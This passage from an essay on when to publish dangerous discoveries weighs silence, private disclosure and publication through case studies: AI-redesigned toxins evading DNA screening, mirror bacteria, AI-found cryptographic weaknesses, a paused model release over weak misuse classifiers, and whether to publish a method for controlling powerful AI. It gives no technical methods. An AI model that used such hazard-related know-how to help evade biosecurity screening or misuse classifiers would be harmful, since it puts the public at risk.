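Silence looks much worse if outsiders who rediscover the method keep it secret, because the defenders never hear of the danger. If the outsiders misuse it at the same 5% a year, the chance of misuse under silence is 40%, even though a four-year defence exists. That is about twice the chance under publication. At 2% a year, the chance under silence is still about 20%. This is the strongest argument for rule 5, because somebody who suspects that hostile people already have the method should not keep quiet. Even in this case, though, telling defenders privately is better than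 publishing.

Faster rediscovery also weakens the case for silence. If the rediscovery rate is 50% a year, silence and publishing each carry a 19% chance of misuse, compared with about 10% for telling the defenders.

These figures measure only whether misuse happens, not how bad it is. They are also based on the assumption that a defence protects everyone as soon as it exists, which is rarely true even of software patches.

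### Repairing DNA screening first

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers, working entirely on computers, found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins in forms that this software often missed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they then copied the way the security industry handles flaws, and worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to build and distribute patches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, described the weakness and the patches in *Science* in October 2025.

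The project took about two years, roughly eight times the industry's 90-day period. It suited responsible disclosure because only a limited number of companies had to act, and they could do so by updating software. Telling the public earlier would have helped little, since ordinary people do not screen DNA orders.

The repair was good but incomplete. The patched software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, and a patch does nothing about a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. In July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

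The team therefore still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper but divided the data and code into tiers according to how dangerous they might be. Researchers who want the restricted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

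Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme. The arrangements allow material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

Rule 3 does not provide for a secret shared with a managed list of people. If the committee approved 50 people, the yearly chance of a leak would be 18% at a leak rate of 0.4% per person per year, or about 1% at the FBI rate. An 18% chance would be alarming for an easy pandemic recipe, but it is more tolerable here because the companies installed the patches before the list began to grow.

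### Publishing a warning without a method

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to tell everyone at once about the danger of mirror bacteria, publishing an article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought making such an organism would take at least another decade and a great deal of money.

Publication was sensible mainly because of that estimate. In the calculation above, misuse can begin within a year of publication. But if nobody can misuse a method for ten years, and a defence takes less than ten, publishing adds no risk before the defence is ready. The defence in this case is an agreement among laboratories and funders not to do the research. No small group could have arranged that in private, because everyone who might fund or attempt the work has to know what to avoid.

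Some risk remains. A government that wanted a terrible weapon now knows that leading biologists consider mirror bacteria possible and very dangerous. The agreement could also fail if one capable laboratory refused to join. But a confidential report to a few governments would have left other researchers working towards mirror bacteria, unaware of the danger.

Nielsen made a smaller decision when he cut the section on viruses from the published text of his January 2026 talk. He had used it to show that people sometimes discover destructive powers unexpectedly, and that several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse.

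All the facts Nielsen left out were already public, so there was no secret to protect and no patch to wait for. He notes that critics can call such a discussion too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them, but he still judged omission the better choice. His argument lost little as a result. He illustrates the first point with a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that produced an explosion two and a half times as large as expected, and he remarks that the history of nuclear weapons could illustrate the second. The omission also protects little, because a determined reader could collect the same facts. It mainly keeps them from people who would not have thought of looking.

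### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

A more serious test of rule 5 came in the first week of December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. At least two groups therefore had the finding, which is MadHatter's condition for a duty to broadcast. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They gave no date for releasing these details.

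Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, already offers a defence. It relies on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect the official American standards for it. But organisations everywhere still have to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to switch their own systems and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the attack methods today would be like publishing the details of a software flaw when the patch is ready but few people have installed it.

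A new cipher does not protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The companies' situation therefore fits both the top and bottom rows of the table. If the weaknesses would help someone read those stored copies, there is a reason to keep the methods secret even after everyone has changed ciphers, until the old messages no longer matter.

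The companies and the government could not warn people without revealing something. Tsai's collection of reactions includes one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but could not give details. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two main families of older methods. The owner of an old system needs to know that, but it would also help a rival laboratory, which now knows that AI models found something there. As with Ted Taylor's remark about a simple bomb, a capable listener can treat the warning as a reason to search.

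News of a discovery may also have leaked before the announcement. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported on 30 November that rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated among AI industry insiders over the weekend, and that some experts thought the claims were overblown. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings.

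Some of this talk may have been about a different result, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, explains that the result slightly weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards and that the company saw no real-world risk. Anthropic published one cryptographic result and withheld another within a week, and its decisions seem to have depended on whether anyone could use the result to do harm. As far as the public knows, the withheld methods have not leaked.

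MadHatter's suspicion of governments is more plausible here than it was with the CDC. The NSA breaks foreign ciphers as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from knowing about a weakness that others don't. Outsiders can't tell whether it has used this one. But the agency is urging everyone to change ciphers, which helps remove that advantage for future messages and is hard to explain if the secrecy is only a power play.

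It is unclear how urgent the problem is. Officials see no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), but researchers expect the attacks to improve. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group may well do the same. On the invented figures above, if others rediscover a weakness quickly, silence is useless, but private disclosure still carries about half the risk of publication.

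### Holding back an AI model

A company that releases an AI model also makes available whatever users can get it to work out, including methods nobody has written down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. He said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei's essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

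The pause on releases lasts until the classifiers are good enough, which is the condition that matters most in the calculation. It allows for limited disclosure, because staff and outside evaluators can use a model before the public does. Unless the company gives out the weights, releasing a model is also less final than publishing a method, which nobody can withdraw. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter later or withdraw the model.

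For a paused model, the equivalent of rediscovery is a rival releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that competitors will copy responsible practices, partly because they want to recruit the same people, and he asks for legislation that would apply to all of them. If neither happens, the pause protects the public only while Anthropic is ahead.

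Outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic to decide when its classifiers are ready. Amodei describes such delays as costly, which would be evidence of sincerity, but investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that restraint can also be good publicity, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

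### Deciding in advance who may know

All these decisions came after somebody had found something or built it. Conjecture tries to settle the question when a project begins. Its policy applies to information that would speed up the development of powerful AI, and places each project in one of three tiers:

- *Secret* projects have a written list of everyone who knows about them, always including an appointed coordinator. These people may discuss the project only with one another, apart from details they have agreed in writing to share more widely.
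- *Private* projects are open to particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff and those of another research organisation. Nobody may publish the information or post it on a public forum.
- *Public* projects are open to everyone, though staff should still use discretion, since they cannot take the information back.

Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Making a project more open is harder. A secret project can become private only if all the members and the coordinator agree, and a private project can become public only if all the members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

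These rules give every member a veto, which guards against the unilateralist's curse but makes Conjecture more likely to withhold results it should publish. Conjecture has a reason to prefer that mistake, because it can still publish a secret later. But a useful result may lose much of its value while members wait for the last objector to agree, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI.

The policy also covers attention hazards. Staff should not let outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training AI systems faster, because knowing this could lead others to try the technique. But staff may say that they are working on something secret, and if someone asks directly, they should admit that they are withholding information and explain why. jessicata's complaint about MIRI's ban on asking colleagues about secret projects would not apply to a rule like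 this one.

Tiers control how far a finding spreads, but they do not ensure that anyone works on a defence. If a secret project's list includes only its own researchers, the project takes on the risks of several holders but gains only the benefits of silence. The list would have to include somebody who can reduce the danger to gain the advantage shown in the table for limited disclosure.

### When the finding is also a defence

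In January 2025 a LessWrong user asked what someone should consider before publishing a way to make AI corrigible, or willing to accept correction from the people in charge of it. Most AI safety researchers would welcome such a method. The user worried that a method that worked for anyone would let many kinds of people, including would-be tyrants, control very powerful AI. It might reduce the risk of human extinction but increase the risk of enormous suffering under a dictator.

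Several people who replied would publish any solution to the problem of controlling powerful AI. They expected companies to build such AI with or without a solution, so withholding one would only make the result more dangerous. One compared AI policy to people in a crowded room fighting over who gets to hold a bomb, and thought it more important to defuse the bomb. This person agreed that publishing would be a mistake if the world already knew how to build AI that works for everyone's benefit, because a method for making AI obey one person would then only add a danger.

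One answer started from the saying about two people and a secret and applied MadHatter's model. It recommended showing the apparent solution to a group chosen by the discoverer. If the group finds that it does not work, the discoverer should publish it. If it works, they should decide together what to do next, but publish by default after a reasonable delay.

This procedure is better than rule 5 in at least one respect. Rule 5 requires the discoverer to report to a local government, which might have no one able to judge the idea and might be the body the discoverer fears would misuse it. A chosen group can include people who know the subject. Its members may share the discoverer's blind spots, but they can at least catch a mistake before anybody treats a failed idea as dangerous.

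The reasoning about a pandemic recipe does not fully apply to a method for controlling AI, because the method is itself a defence. If it is kept secret, companies will build AI without it, whereas keeping a recipe secret leaves the world no more dangerous than before. Publishing the method is better if it reduces the risk from uncontrolled AI by more than it increases the risk of people abusing AI they control. People who estimate these risks differently may accept this rule and still disagree about whether to publish.

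Under limited disclosure, the discoverer could give the method only to careful developers, but this would leave out the careless ones, who may be the most likely to lose control of an AI and who need the method at least as much. If a dozen companies in several countries are close to building such a system, sharing the method with all of them would mean that thousands of people knew it. The discoverer would then mostly be deciding how long to wait before publishing, and during any month of waiting, one of those companies might finish its system without knowing how to control it.
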